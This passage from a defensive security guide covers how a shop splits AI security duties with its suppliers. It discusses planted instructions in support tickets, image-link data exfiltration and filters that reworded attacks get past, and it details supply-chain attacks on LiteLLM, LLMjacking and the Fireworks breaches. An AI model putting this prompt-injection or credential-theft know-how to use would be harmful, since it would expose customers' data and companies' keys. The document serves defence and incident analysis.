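Patching one route may leave others open. According to Claw Times (2026), which relays a VentureBeat report, Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent data from leaking, and Salesforce now requires a person to confirm agents' email actions by default. If that is right, Salesforce's change is more useful than Microsoft's, because it limits the action whatever the model has read and applies to customers who would never have looked for the setting. David C credits better defaults with helping to make SQL injection rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins.

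The most workable division is to make whoever writes the program that acts on the model's answers responsible for limiting the damage from a successful attack. That means the shop for its assistant and the help-desk company for its AI feature. The model's maker should make the model harder to trick and publish how often attacks still succeed, because customers need that figure to decide which tools to give the model. AWS rightly says that its customers must protect their own applications, but it also asks them to prevent prompt injection, which nobody yet knows how to do.

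### Why a framework needs a contract

CoSAI's framework doesn't bind anyone. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to agree on them with each supplier. If the shop fills in CoSAI's tables, it records only its own view of what the help-desk company is responsible for, and the help-desk company can ignore that view until it signs an agreement. Helping to write the framework doesn't commit a company to apply it either. Anthropic contributed, but according to Chuvala, nobody had mapped the framework to Anthropic's services by June 2026, so he did it himself.

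CoSAI's timetable allows 30 days for assessment and another month for updating supplier contracts, which is optimistic for a small customer in the middle of a three-year contract.

A contract with a supplier also doesn't decide what the shop owes its own customers. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay the passenger $812.02. People whose addresses leak from the assistant will complain to the shop, and the supplier contracts matter mainly when the shop tries to recover its costs.

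Even with a good contract, some controls fail unless both the supplier and the customer act. Curry and Beanish note that Google's model service can record prompts and answers but does not do so by default, except to monitor for abuse. A customer that never turns recording on will have little to examine after an attack. Google also releases corrected versions of its ready-made software images when it finds vulnerabilities, but customers have to make sure they are using them. To replace a leaked key, the supplier has to issue a new one, the customer's engineer has to install it, and the supplier then has to cancel the old one. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service itself and the customer responsible for those on its own side. The customer should write down both parties' steps for controls like these and rehearse them with the supplier.

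### What Article 25 of the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act imposes a division of duties, but only for some systems. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these requirements fall on the system's "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 25 covers the provider's suppliers, and customers who change the system they bought.

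A company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

A customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The provider's duties for that system then pass from the original provider to the customer, but the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information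 and reasonable technical access. This obligation doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The support assistant is probably not high-risk, since it answers questions and pays refunds. But if the head of customer support started using the help desk's AI feature to rate staff on their tickets, the shop could become the provider of a high-risk system, because evaluating workers is on the Act's high-risk list. The shop has never seen that system's code, and the help-desk company wouldn't have to hand over its documentation if it had ruled out high-risk uses.

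Adding a security control can raise the same issue. Keeping a separate log for a purchased high-risk system is unlikely to affect its compliance. A filter that deletes part of the input could make the system less accurate, and might then count as a substantial modification. Before installing such a filter, the customer should ask the provider whether the original assessment allows for it.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

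### The responsibility table

The shop can now fill in a table for its assistant and help desk. Each row names one person at the shop who is responsible for the result, and lists the work for the shop and for the supplier. "Not in contract" marks something the shop wants but the supplier has not yet agreed to.

| Control | Who answers for it at the shop | Supplier's part | Shop's part |
|---|---|---|---|
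| Lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's record | Lead engineer for the assistant | None | Write the check in ordinary code and test it with planted tickets |
| Limits on refunds | Finance manager | Payment service refuses refunds above the key's limit | Set the limit; check the order and card before sending a request |
| Model's resistance to planted instructions | Lead engineer for the assistant | Model's maker trains against attacks and publishes how often they succeed (not in contract) | Test the model in the assistant; limit its tools on the assumption that some attacks will work |
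| Screening of tickets before the model reads them | Lead engineer for the assistant | None | Screen new tickets and those already in the index |
| Masking of card numbers sent to the hosted model | Lead engineer for the assistant | None | Run the filter before every request |
| Masking of card numbers in the help desk's AI feature | Head of customer support | Help-desk company provides a setting that covers attachments (not in contract) | Keep the feature off until the setting exists, then turn it on and ask for proof that it works |
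| Records of prompts, answers and tool calls | Lead engineer for the assistant | Tracing service stores the records and restricts access to them | Send complete records with card numbers masked, and review them |
| Security updates on rented machines | Head of infrastructure | Cloud company updates the systems underneath | Update the operating systems and the shop's own programs |
| Separation of the shop's database from other customers' data | Head of infrastructure | Cloud company keeps customers apart and provides audit reports | Read the reports; decide which accounts can read each table |
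| Response to a leak | Head of infrastructure | Each supplier investigates its own service and alerts the shop within a day (not in contract) | Cut off access, work out whose data leaked and tell them |

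## Placing controls and logs on the customer's side

The shop must do most of the work in the responsibility table, and it can do so only at the five points it runs or configures itself.

| Control point | What it sees | What it can block | Main cost | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exit | Which services the shop's machines contact, and how much data they send | Connections to services that aren't on a list | Keeping the list current | Traffic from suppliers' machines and personal phones |
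| Accounts and permissions | Which account made each request to a cloud service | Actions the account has no permission for | Working out what each program needs | A thief with a valid key |
| Gateway | Full text of every request and answer that passes through it | Unapproved models, overspending | Another program to run and secure | Anyone who calls the model's supplier directly |
| Filters before and after the model | The text itself | Card numbers, suspicious instructions | Delays and false alarms | Reworded text, photos |
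| Limits on tools | Each action the model asks for, and for which customer | Actions that break a fixed rule | Code for every tool | Tools that run on the supplier's servers |

### Network exits and private connections

A firewall at the network exit can restrict the shop's machines to a list of services. The assistant needs perhaps ten, and an upload to any other address fails, even if malicious code on the machine attempts it. The list has to contain exact names, because attackers register names that resemble real ones. It also needs to be narrow, because if it allows all of a cloud company's storage, a thief can open an account there and send the data to it.

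A private connection is a route from the shop's machines to a managed service that stays inside the cloud company's network. Encryption already protects text sent over the public internet, so the main benefit is that the shop can refuse requests that arrive any other way. On AWS, for example, a policy can make the assistant's credentials work only through the shop's own private connection. The policy blocks a thief who copies the credentials to a rented server, but it also blocks an engineer using them from a laptop at home, so the shop should test it before enforcing it. The connection costs a small hourly fee.

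Private connections are mostly available for models bought through a cloud company. The shop buys its model directly from the maker, so it should ask whether the maker can restrict the API key to the shop's network addresses. Neither measure inspects the text of messages, so either would still let a card number through.

### Accounts and permissions

Cloud companies check permissions on every request, wherever it comes from. The assistant's account should be able to call one model and do little else, so it should not be able to create users or switch on other models. The shop can also set a rule for all its cloud accounts that forbids switching on models in accounts where nobody uses them.

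Restricting permissions mostly takes engineers' time, because they have to find out which permissions a program uses, remove the rest, and fix any month-end tasks that break. A thief with the assistant's key has the same permissions as the assistant. A key that permits calls to a model permits any number of them unless a separate control limits them.

### What a gateway does

With a gateway, the shop's programs no longer hold the model supplier's key. Each program sends its requests to the gateway with a key issued by the gateway. The gateway checks which models that key may use and how much has been spent with it, then runs any filters. It then adds the supplier's key, forwards the request and records the answer. If one program leaks its key, the shop can cancel that key without interrupting the other programs.

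LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. Its *v1.100.0* release notes describe budgets for groups of users, as well as sets of tools that the gateway enforces for each team and user. *v1.81.14* added three filters that run on the gateway without calling another service.

The firewall should let only the gateway connect to the model's supplier. Otherwise, a developer can put a supplier key directly into a program, and the program's requests will bypass the gateway's logging and limits.

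Gateways also fail. LiteLLM reports that a bug in its gateway stopped the reuse of text that a model had already processed for six days in July 2026. The bug affected customers running the coding tool Claude Code through Amazon's model service, and their daily spending rose two- to threefold. The answers remained correct, so the only symptoms were the bill and a statistic that few people watch. In September, another fault made one customer's gateways run out of memory, and thousands of requests failed while the platform was down. Without a gateway, that customer's programs would have kept working as long as the model supplier's service did.

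### Filters before and after the model

The card-number filter is relatively easy to write because card numbers have a fixed form. It looks for 13 to 19 digits, allowing for spaces and hyphens, and then applies the Luhn check, which every valid card number passes and about nine in ten random numbers fail. The filter will therefore mask about one in ten order numbers of the same length, and the assistant won't be able to find those orders unless the shop exempts its own format. The filter will also miss a card number that a customer spells out in words, splits across two messages or sends as a photo.

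Prompt injection has no fixed form, so filters for it are usually models that score how suspicious a text looks. Suppose a filter catches 99% of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. At 20,000 conversations a day, it would interrupt about 200 honest customers. An attacker who tried 300 wordings would get about three past it, and probably more, since attackers learn from each refusal. Such a filter reduces the number of successful attacks, but the shop still has to limit what those attacks can do. If the filter runs on another company's servers, that company becomes one more supplier that reads every message.

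A filter on the answers can look for email addresses or card numbers that don't belong to the signed-in customer. It can also remove links to unknown images. If a chat window loads an image from an attacker's server, the image's address can carry customer data that the model put there. The filter delays answers because the assistant displays them word by word, and the filter has to hold back enough text to judge it.

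### Limits on connected tools

The application receives each tool request in a fixed format and can check which customer is signed in, so it can apply exact rules. The shop already limits each refund, but that doesn't limit the total. An attacker who finds a trick that works could take $50,000 in 500 conversations at $100 each. The application should therefore keep a running total and hold further refunds for staff approval once the day's sum passes, say, twice the normal amount. Real customers will then have to wait when a faulty product causes a rush of refunds.

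These rules don't apply to tools that run on the model supplier's own servers. Many suppliers offer web search or code execution this way. When the model generates a search query, the supplier runs the search and returns the result to the model before the shop receives anything. The shop's tool code never runs, and only the connection to the model's supplier passes through its firewall. Yet the search query may contain a customer's address, and the web page may contain planted instructions. The shop can leave such tools off, or write its own search tool and check each query before it goes out.

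### AI features and personal accounts outside the shop's network

The help desk's AI feature bypasses the shop's firewall, gateway and filters. But the help desk holds a token for the shop's order system, which the shop runs, so the shop can count the orders the help desk looks up and revoke the token if the number jumps from 50 an hour to 5,000. This protects the order system, but not the tickets the help desk already has.

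The shop can only partly control how staff use personal chatbot accounts. It can block public chatbots on company laptops. Some suppliers also let a company's web proxy label traffic so that employees can sign in only to the company's own workspace. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the label, which makes the proxy itself a sensitive system. Neither measure stops an employee from typing a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a phone that uses a mobile network.

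### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A gateway is the most capable of these controls, and attackers compromised the best-known open-source one twice in 2026. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the first attack to Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, someone exploited a badly configured workflow in the Trivy project and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

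On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change Trivy's GitHub action, which other projects use to run the scanner automatically. The group redirected 76 of the action's 77 version labels to malicious code. Projects that used those labels ran the attackers' program, which copied secrets from the build machine. The real scan then ran and produced normal output.

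LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company that maintains LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that made this dangerous.

- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included permanent keys for publishing new releases.
- The build did not pin Trivy, meaning that it didn't insist on one exact, known copy.

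On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded it directly. The malicious code in this version ran when the gateway started. Thirteen minutes later they published 1.82.8, which added a ".pth" file. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so the code now ran on an affected machine even when the Python program being started didn't use LiteLLM.

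According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories, including cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for every model supplier the machine used. The code used any AWS credentials it found to fetch more secrets from AWS's secret store. It encrypted everything it collected and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to LiteLLM. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes.

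Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious code exposed the attackers because, through their mistake, it kept starting new copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says it took about three hours. But LiteLLM warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, and a company checking its records should use that longer period. The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, because the image pinned the versions of its components. Customers of the hosted version, LiteLLM Cloud, were also unaffected.

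Estimates of how many organisations were exposed range from about 2,100 to more than 2,500. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* gives the higher figure, but it is an AI-generated summary of news reports and doesn't explain the count. The gap probably comes from how each estimate treats companies that, like McMahon, received LiteLLM through another package. The summary also gives 434,000 affected "software pipelines", which would be over 170 per organisation, so the figure more likely counts something smaller, such as individual files. All these numbers describe exposure, and when Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen credentials.

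### The second LiteLLM compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build, replaced its keys and began signing its container images so that users could check the images' origin. On 21 October 2026, its own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key in a public code repository. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and put the key on a list for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents. That system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole account. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens, then started a release with one and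 approved it with the other. Approval normally required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster.

This time the official container images were malicious too. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these included the "latest" and "main-stable" images, which many users install automatically. The code also took model suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

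A gateway improves security by keeping supplier keys out of every other program, but it also puts all the keys in one place. The gateway is also a program written by other people, with its own dependencies. In March, for example, users of the LiteLLM gateway depended on a vulnerability scanner that most of them had not chosen.

### The Braintrust incident of May 2026

Hosted products can gather keys in the same way. Braintrust sells software that records and evaluates what AI applications do, much like the shop's tracing service, and customers can store their keys for model suppliers in it. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behavior, Braintrust found that someone had got into one of its AWS accounts. It locked the account and emailed customers the next day. SecurityWeek reports that the account probably gave the attackers access to customers' model keys, and that Braintrust advised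 all customers to replace them. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, quotes a notice in which the company said it had contained the incident and brought in outside experts.

At least one customer was a confirmed victim, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Their own systems may all have been secure. The shop's inventory lists the conversations that its tracing service stores, but someone should also check whether an engineer ever pasted a model key into that service's settings.

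### Running a gateway, buying one, or having none

A gateway is more useful when more programs use models. Without one, a company with ten applications and four model suppliers would have to write, test and update the same filter ten times. The shop has only one application and one model, so it can put its filter, log and request counter in a small module of the assistant's own code and keep the model key in its cloud company's secret store. That gives it most of the benefits without adding another service that can fail or leak keys. Other packages may still install LiteLLM, so the shop needs to search its software for that name.

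If the shop later runs a gateway, it should pin an exact version and wait at least a day before installing a new one. That wait would have kept out all three malicious releases, which were gone within hours. Checking the signature would not have caught the October release, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it.

Waiting to install updates can leave vulnerabilities unfixed. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks gateway keys. A company that stayed on 1.82.6 would have avoided the malicious code but kept a serious vulnerability. Somebody therefore has to read the security notices and install urgent fixes early. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit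 the flaw.

The gateway should also run on its own machine, hold credentials only for model suppliers, and be able to connect only to those suppliers. In both attacks, the malicious code sent the stolen data to a lookalike domain. A strict list of permitted destinations, enforced at the network exit, would have blocked the upload.

When a company buys a hosted gateway, the supplier does the patching. That worked well for LiteLLM Cloud's customers, who escaped the March attack and received the fix for a later login flaw before the flaw was announced. But a hosted gateway holds many customers' keys, which makes it a more attractive target than any single customer, and all their prompts pass through it. Buying makes sense for a company that uses many models and has nobody to maintain a gateway. The company should give the hosted gateway a separate model key with a low spending cap, so that it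 can cancel the key without stopping anything else.

### Which logs exist by default

After any of these incidents, a company needs logs to find out what the thief did. Cloud companies roughly divide logged events into management events, such as creating a user or changing a permission, and data events, such as reading a file. They usually log management events automatically but charge extra to log data events, because a busy system can produce millions of data events a day.

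| Cloud company | Kept by default | What the customer has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events for 90 days, including ordinary calls to models on its Bedrock service, but not their text | Reads of individual stored files; the text of prompts and answers; storage beyond 90 days |
| Google Cloud | Administrative changes for 400 days | Records of reading data in most services; the text of prompts and answers |
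| Microsoft Azure | Changes to services for 90 days | Detailed logs from each service, including its model service |

The default logs can therefore show that a stranger used the shop's account, but often not what the stranger took, as in the Qubole attack. Recording data events for every file is expensive, so the shop should start with the storage that holds customer data and backups. It needs to decide separately whether to turn on auditing for managed databases, because most don't record who read which row without it.

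The shop's best record of the hosted model's activity is the one it makes itself. For each request, the application can record the time, customer, model version, text with card numbers masked, tool requests and the supplier's request number, which lets the supplier find the same request in its own records. The assistant already sends two gigabytes a day to its tracing service. At that rate, 90 days of logs come to 180 gigabytes, which costs little to store. The logs should go to a separate account that the assistant can write to but not delete from, so that a thief with the assistant's credentials can't erase the evidence.

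A log of full conversations is also another copy of customers' data, and it may include information nobody meant to record. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that some custom filters caused the gateway to write API keys in plain text to its logs, where anyone with access to the traces could read them. The shop should search its logs for keys and card numbers from time to time.

None of this covers the help desk. If the shop's help desk plan includes an administrator log, that log may show who switched on the AI feature.

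### Theft of access to hosted models

Thieves want model keys because they can sell the access. Security companies call this LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) draws on cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's main figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access. In 2024 the security company Sysdig had estimated that stolen access to the most expensive models could cost over $100,000 a day, and Mandiant has now seen charges that high.

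*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves collect stolen keys in their own gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", and sell access through them. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company paid almost $1 million for the usage. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, has seen thieves add an exposed key to a resale service within minutes.

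Organisations that don't use AI can also be victims. In several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on model services that the organisation had never activated. Red Sky Alliance describes one such theft on AWS in which the thief used a leaked administrator key to create a new user, subscribed to models through AWS's marketplace and started sending requests. Creating a user and subscribing to a model are management events, which AWS records by default, so the shop only needs to add an alert for them. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of a model as a critical incident.

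An alert on spending is slower. AWS refreshes its budget figures at most three times a day, so an alert could arrive eight hours late. By then, a thief spending $100,000 a day would have spent about $33,000.

The threshold can add to the loss. Suppose the shop normally spends $1,000 a day on its model and has set an alert at $30,000 a month. If the theft begins on the fourth day of the month, after $3,000 of ordinary use, the thief can spend nearly $27,000 before reaching the threshold. An eight-hour delay after that brings the loss to about $60,000. With a daily threshold of $2,000, the same delay would begin within the first half-hour of the theft.

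Some thefts may be much faster. Sugue reports a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, apparently separate from the one that cost almost $1 million. The headline of *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the request count and the cost together. If both figures belong to the same theft, eight hours cost about 30 times as much as in the calculation above.

Counting requests gives an earlier warning than the bill. If each of the shop's conversations takes five requests, the assistant makes about 33,000 in eight hours, and 500,000 would be 15 times the normal number. The count has to come from the model supplier's usage data or the cloud company's metrics, because a thief with the supplier's key doesn't go through the shop's gateway. It should also cover the whole account, because one thief in Google's report kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts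 while watching the victim's billing page. Separate alerts on each of those short-lived accounts could have missed the total.

A hard cap at the supplier is safer still, because it stops the spending without waiting for anyone to read an alert. Many cloud budgets only send a message, so the shop has to check that its cap blocks further requests. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a thief could cost the shop at most $2,000 before the cap took effect, but the assistant would also stop answering customers until the next day or until someone raised the cap. If each program has its own key and cap, a theft from the test system won't shut down the assistant. The assistant could still reach its own cap, so the staff who take over conversations should know what to do when that happens.

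## Limiting the credentials and data a supplier holds

The shop's filters and spending caps don't protect anything it has already given to a supplier. If someone breaks into the help-desk company, the shop's loss depends on which tickets the company still stores and which of the shop's systems the company's token can access. The shop can reduce both only before a break-in happens.

In October 2026 attackers broke into Fireworks AI, an inference provider that also helps its more than 10,000 customers train and test their own models. Cursor and Notion have published accounts of what they lost through Fireworks. Uber has reported a theft through an unnamed supplier, probably Fireworks.

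### The two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission, according to company notices summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The intruder had read settings that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test a model on a set of examples. These settings included API keys and tokens for other services. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

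*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes a notice of 9 November in which Fireworks disclosed that, on 23 October, attackers got into a cloud company that hosted its development machines. The next day, the attackers went through the cloud company to those machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks found that the losses included account and billing records and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. It attributes the attack to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it. Fireworks has not explained how the attackers obtained its internal credentials.

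The table combines the dates that Fireworks, Uber, Cursor and Notion have given.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses credentials from Uber's unnamed supplier to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | The supplier tells Uber, which cuts its connections; Fireworks publishes its first notice |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company |
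| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace offers a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers took a small set of data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks publishes its wider notice |
| 10 November | Uber notifies state authorities |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its full account |

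As David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The 24 October intrusion can't explain Uber's loss, which happened more than two weeks earlier. It may explain Notion's, since Fireworks first contacted Notion nine days after that intrusion, but neither company has said so. Cursor doesn't say when the attacker copied its data.

### Uber's driver's licences

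Uber's supplier reported that someone had stolen its internal credentials and used them to get into Uber's account. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026) reports that the intruder reached images of driver's licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. The files were in cloud storage that Uber had built for this supplier's work. The theft took place on 7 October, according to Uber's filing in Iowa, cited in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

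Lilly states as fact that the supplier was Fireworks, and David writes that all three customers point to Fireworks, but Uber has not named it. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story, credits TechCrunch with identifying Fireworks and adds that neither Uber nor Fireworks immediately answered Reuters' questions. The dates fit, because Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials a day before the theft and published its first notice on the day Uber heard from its supplier. But another AI platform, Andromeda, also had an incident dated 9 October, so the dates alone are not enough to identify the supplier.

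Uber's Cloud Security team oversaw the storage but received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials", according to Uber's notice. Uber had given the supplier separate storage as a precaution, so the stolen credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems.

Setting a deletion date for the files would have reduced the loss most reliably. Uber hasn't said how long it kept them, but if the licences had arrived evenly over a year and Uber had deleted each one after a week, the intruder would have found about 2,900 people's licences instead of 149,346. But Uber would have had to ask a driver for a new photo if a dispute came up later, or keep the originals somewhere the supplier couldn't reach.

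Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* recommends asking whether a supplier needs original images or only the extracted fields. The stolen files suggest that this supplier's job was to extract the fields, so it would have needed the images. Uber could still have moved the extracted text to its own systems and deleted each image as soon as the supplier had read it.

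The institute also recommends restricting where credentials work. Uber could have set its storage to refuse requests from outside the supplier's network. This takes little effort to set up, but the supplier must publish a stable list of addresses, and it loses access if it moves machines without warning. The restriction also might not have stopped this theft. Uber's notice refers to its account with the supplier, so the intruder may have worked from inside the supplier's systems, in which case the requests would have come from allowed addresses.

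An alert on unusual volume would work in either case, provided that Uber pays to log each file the supplier reads. A supplier that processes new licences reads each file about once, soon after it arrives, while a thief reads everything. But at 100 files a second, a program could copy 149,346 images in about 25 minutes, so unless the alert also cuts off access automatically, the security team will mostly learn of losses that have already happened. An automatic cut-off will sometimes stop legitimate work, for example when the supplier reprocesses old files after fixing a bug.

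### Cursor's read-only bucket

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write much of the code. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a storage bucket that it used to share records of agent sessions with Fireworks. Most of the records were from 2025, and all came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training models. The attack went as follows:

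1. The attacker obtained the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from the bucket.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with those, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor uses.
3. The tools contained archived source code, support emails, and more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
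4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, puts the exposure between 2:27 a.m. and 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received the tampered extension, which collected details about the computer and tried to set up permanent remote access for the attacker. On most computers the attacker could not have logged in, because the extension lacked administrator rights and its code contained errors. The extension still added the attacker's key and left scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313, and Cursor had no evidence then that other versions were affected. Its account of 13 November also lists 2.1.312, so users who checked their version in October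 may have wrongly concluded they were safe.

Cursor had limited Fireworks' key to read-only access, which kept the attacker from changing the files. But the attacker could still read them, and they contained more keys. According to Cursor, the records exposed API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers. A tiny share of unredacted records was enough to start an attack that reached the software on other people's computers.

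Redacting secrets before sharing the data would probably have stopped the attack at its second step. A scanner such as TruffleHog can check each record for keys before it enters the bucket. The software is free and inexpensive to run. Most of the expense is the time engineers spend on false alarms and on passwords, which have no fixed format and which scanners often miss. Cursor has since added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data.

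A deletion date would have helped here too. Records from 2025 were at least nine months old in October 2026, so a 90-day limit would have removed most of them. But a supplier that trains models may need the same data again to repeat a run, in which case Cursor would have to keep its own copy and share it again.

Cursor could also have replaced the permanent key with signed links. A program run by the customer signs a link to a single file, using a key that never leaves the customer. The storage service accepts the link until it expires, perhaps 15 minutes later. An intruder who searched the supplier's machines would find links to a few files, most of them already expired. If the intruder controlled those machines, they could still request new links in the supplier's name, but the customer's program could limit the number it issues to a normal day's worth. The customer would have to write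 and maintain that program, and the supplier would have to change its software to request links.

After the attack, Cursor limited credentials across its suppliers to use from certain networks, "where possible". Some suppliers offer no such setting, and some run on rented machines whose addresses change from day to day.

### Notion's AI chats

Notion, which makes an app for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models in the app. It also used Fireworks to classify chats with Notion's AI for Insights, a feature that helps companies understand how their staff use AI. Notion (2026) reports that Fireworks contacted it on the evening of 2 November about a small set of stolen data. Notion examined the set and found only synthetic test data, but still disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.

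Two days later Fireworks warned that attackers might also have taken customer data. On 8 November it confirmed the final set of stolen data, which included transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Disconnecting early was the right decision, but it couldn't recover files that attackers had already copied.

KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract with Notion to keep no data. The article quotes Notion's help page, which says that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". However, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, summarises a notice of 9 November in which Fireworks says that inference and two other products store no customer data by default, and that it has found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from them.

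Both statements could be true if Notion's chats went through a product outside that list. After the attack, Fireworks temporarily switched off batch inference, a service that processes a large file of requests together and usually has to store the file while it works. Classifying thousands of old chats is a typical batch job. But neither company has said that Notion used batch inference, and if Notion used ordinary inference, the two statements conflict. A customer with such a promise needs to know which products it covers.

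Notion removed some information before sending the chats. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which company they came from, and they left out the results of tool calls. This makes the files harder to exploit, but as KIberblick points out, it does little to protect someone who typed a customer's name or a password into the chat.

Notion could have masked names and credentials in the text itself. A model can usually classify a chat as contract drafting without the names of the parties. Masking takes extra computation for every chat, and it will sometimes remove a word that the classifier needs.

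Sending fewer chats may be even simpler. If 30% of a company's chats are about writing, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure between 27% and 33%, however many chats there are. For a workspace with 50,000 chats, 49,000 would never leave Notion. The sample would be too small for reports on individual teams or rare uses, and a small workspace would still have to send nearly everything. Notion could also run a small open-weight model for this job on its own machines, but it would have to maintain them.

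Notion could have deleted its files at Fireworks after each job instead of waiting for a breach. This has little downside if Notion can rerun a failed job from its own copy. But a customer can delete only the copies it can find, and Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept data it wasn't supposed to have.

### Keys stored with other AI platforms

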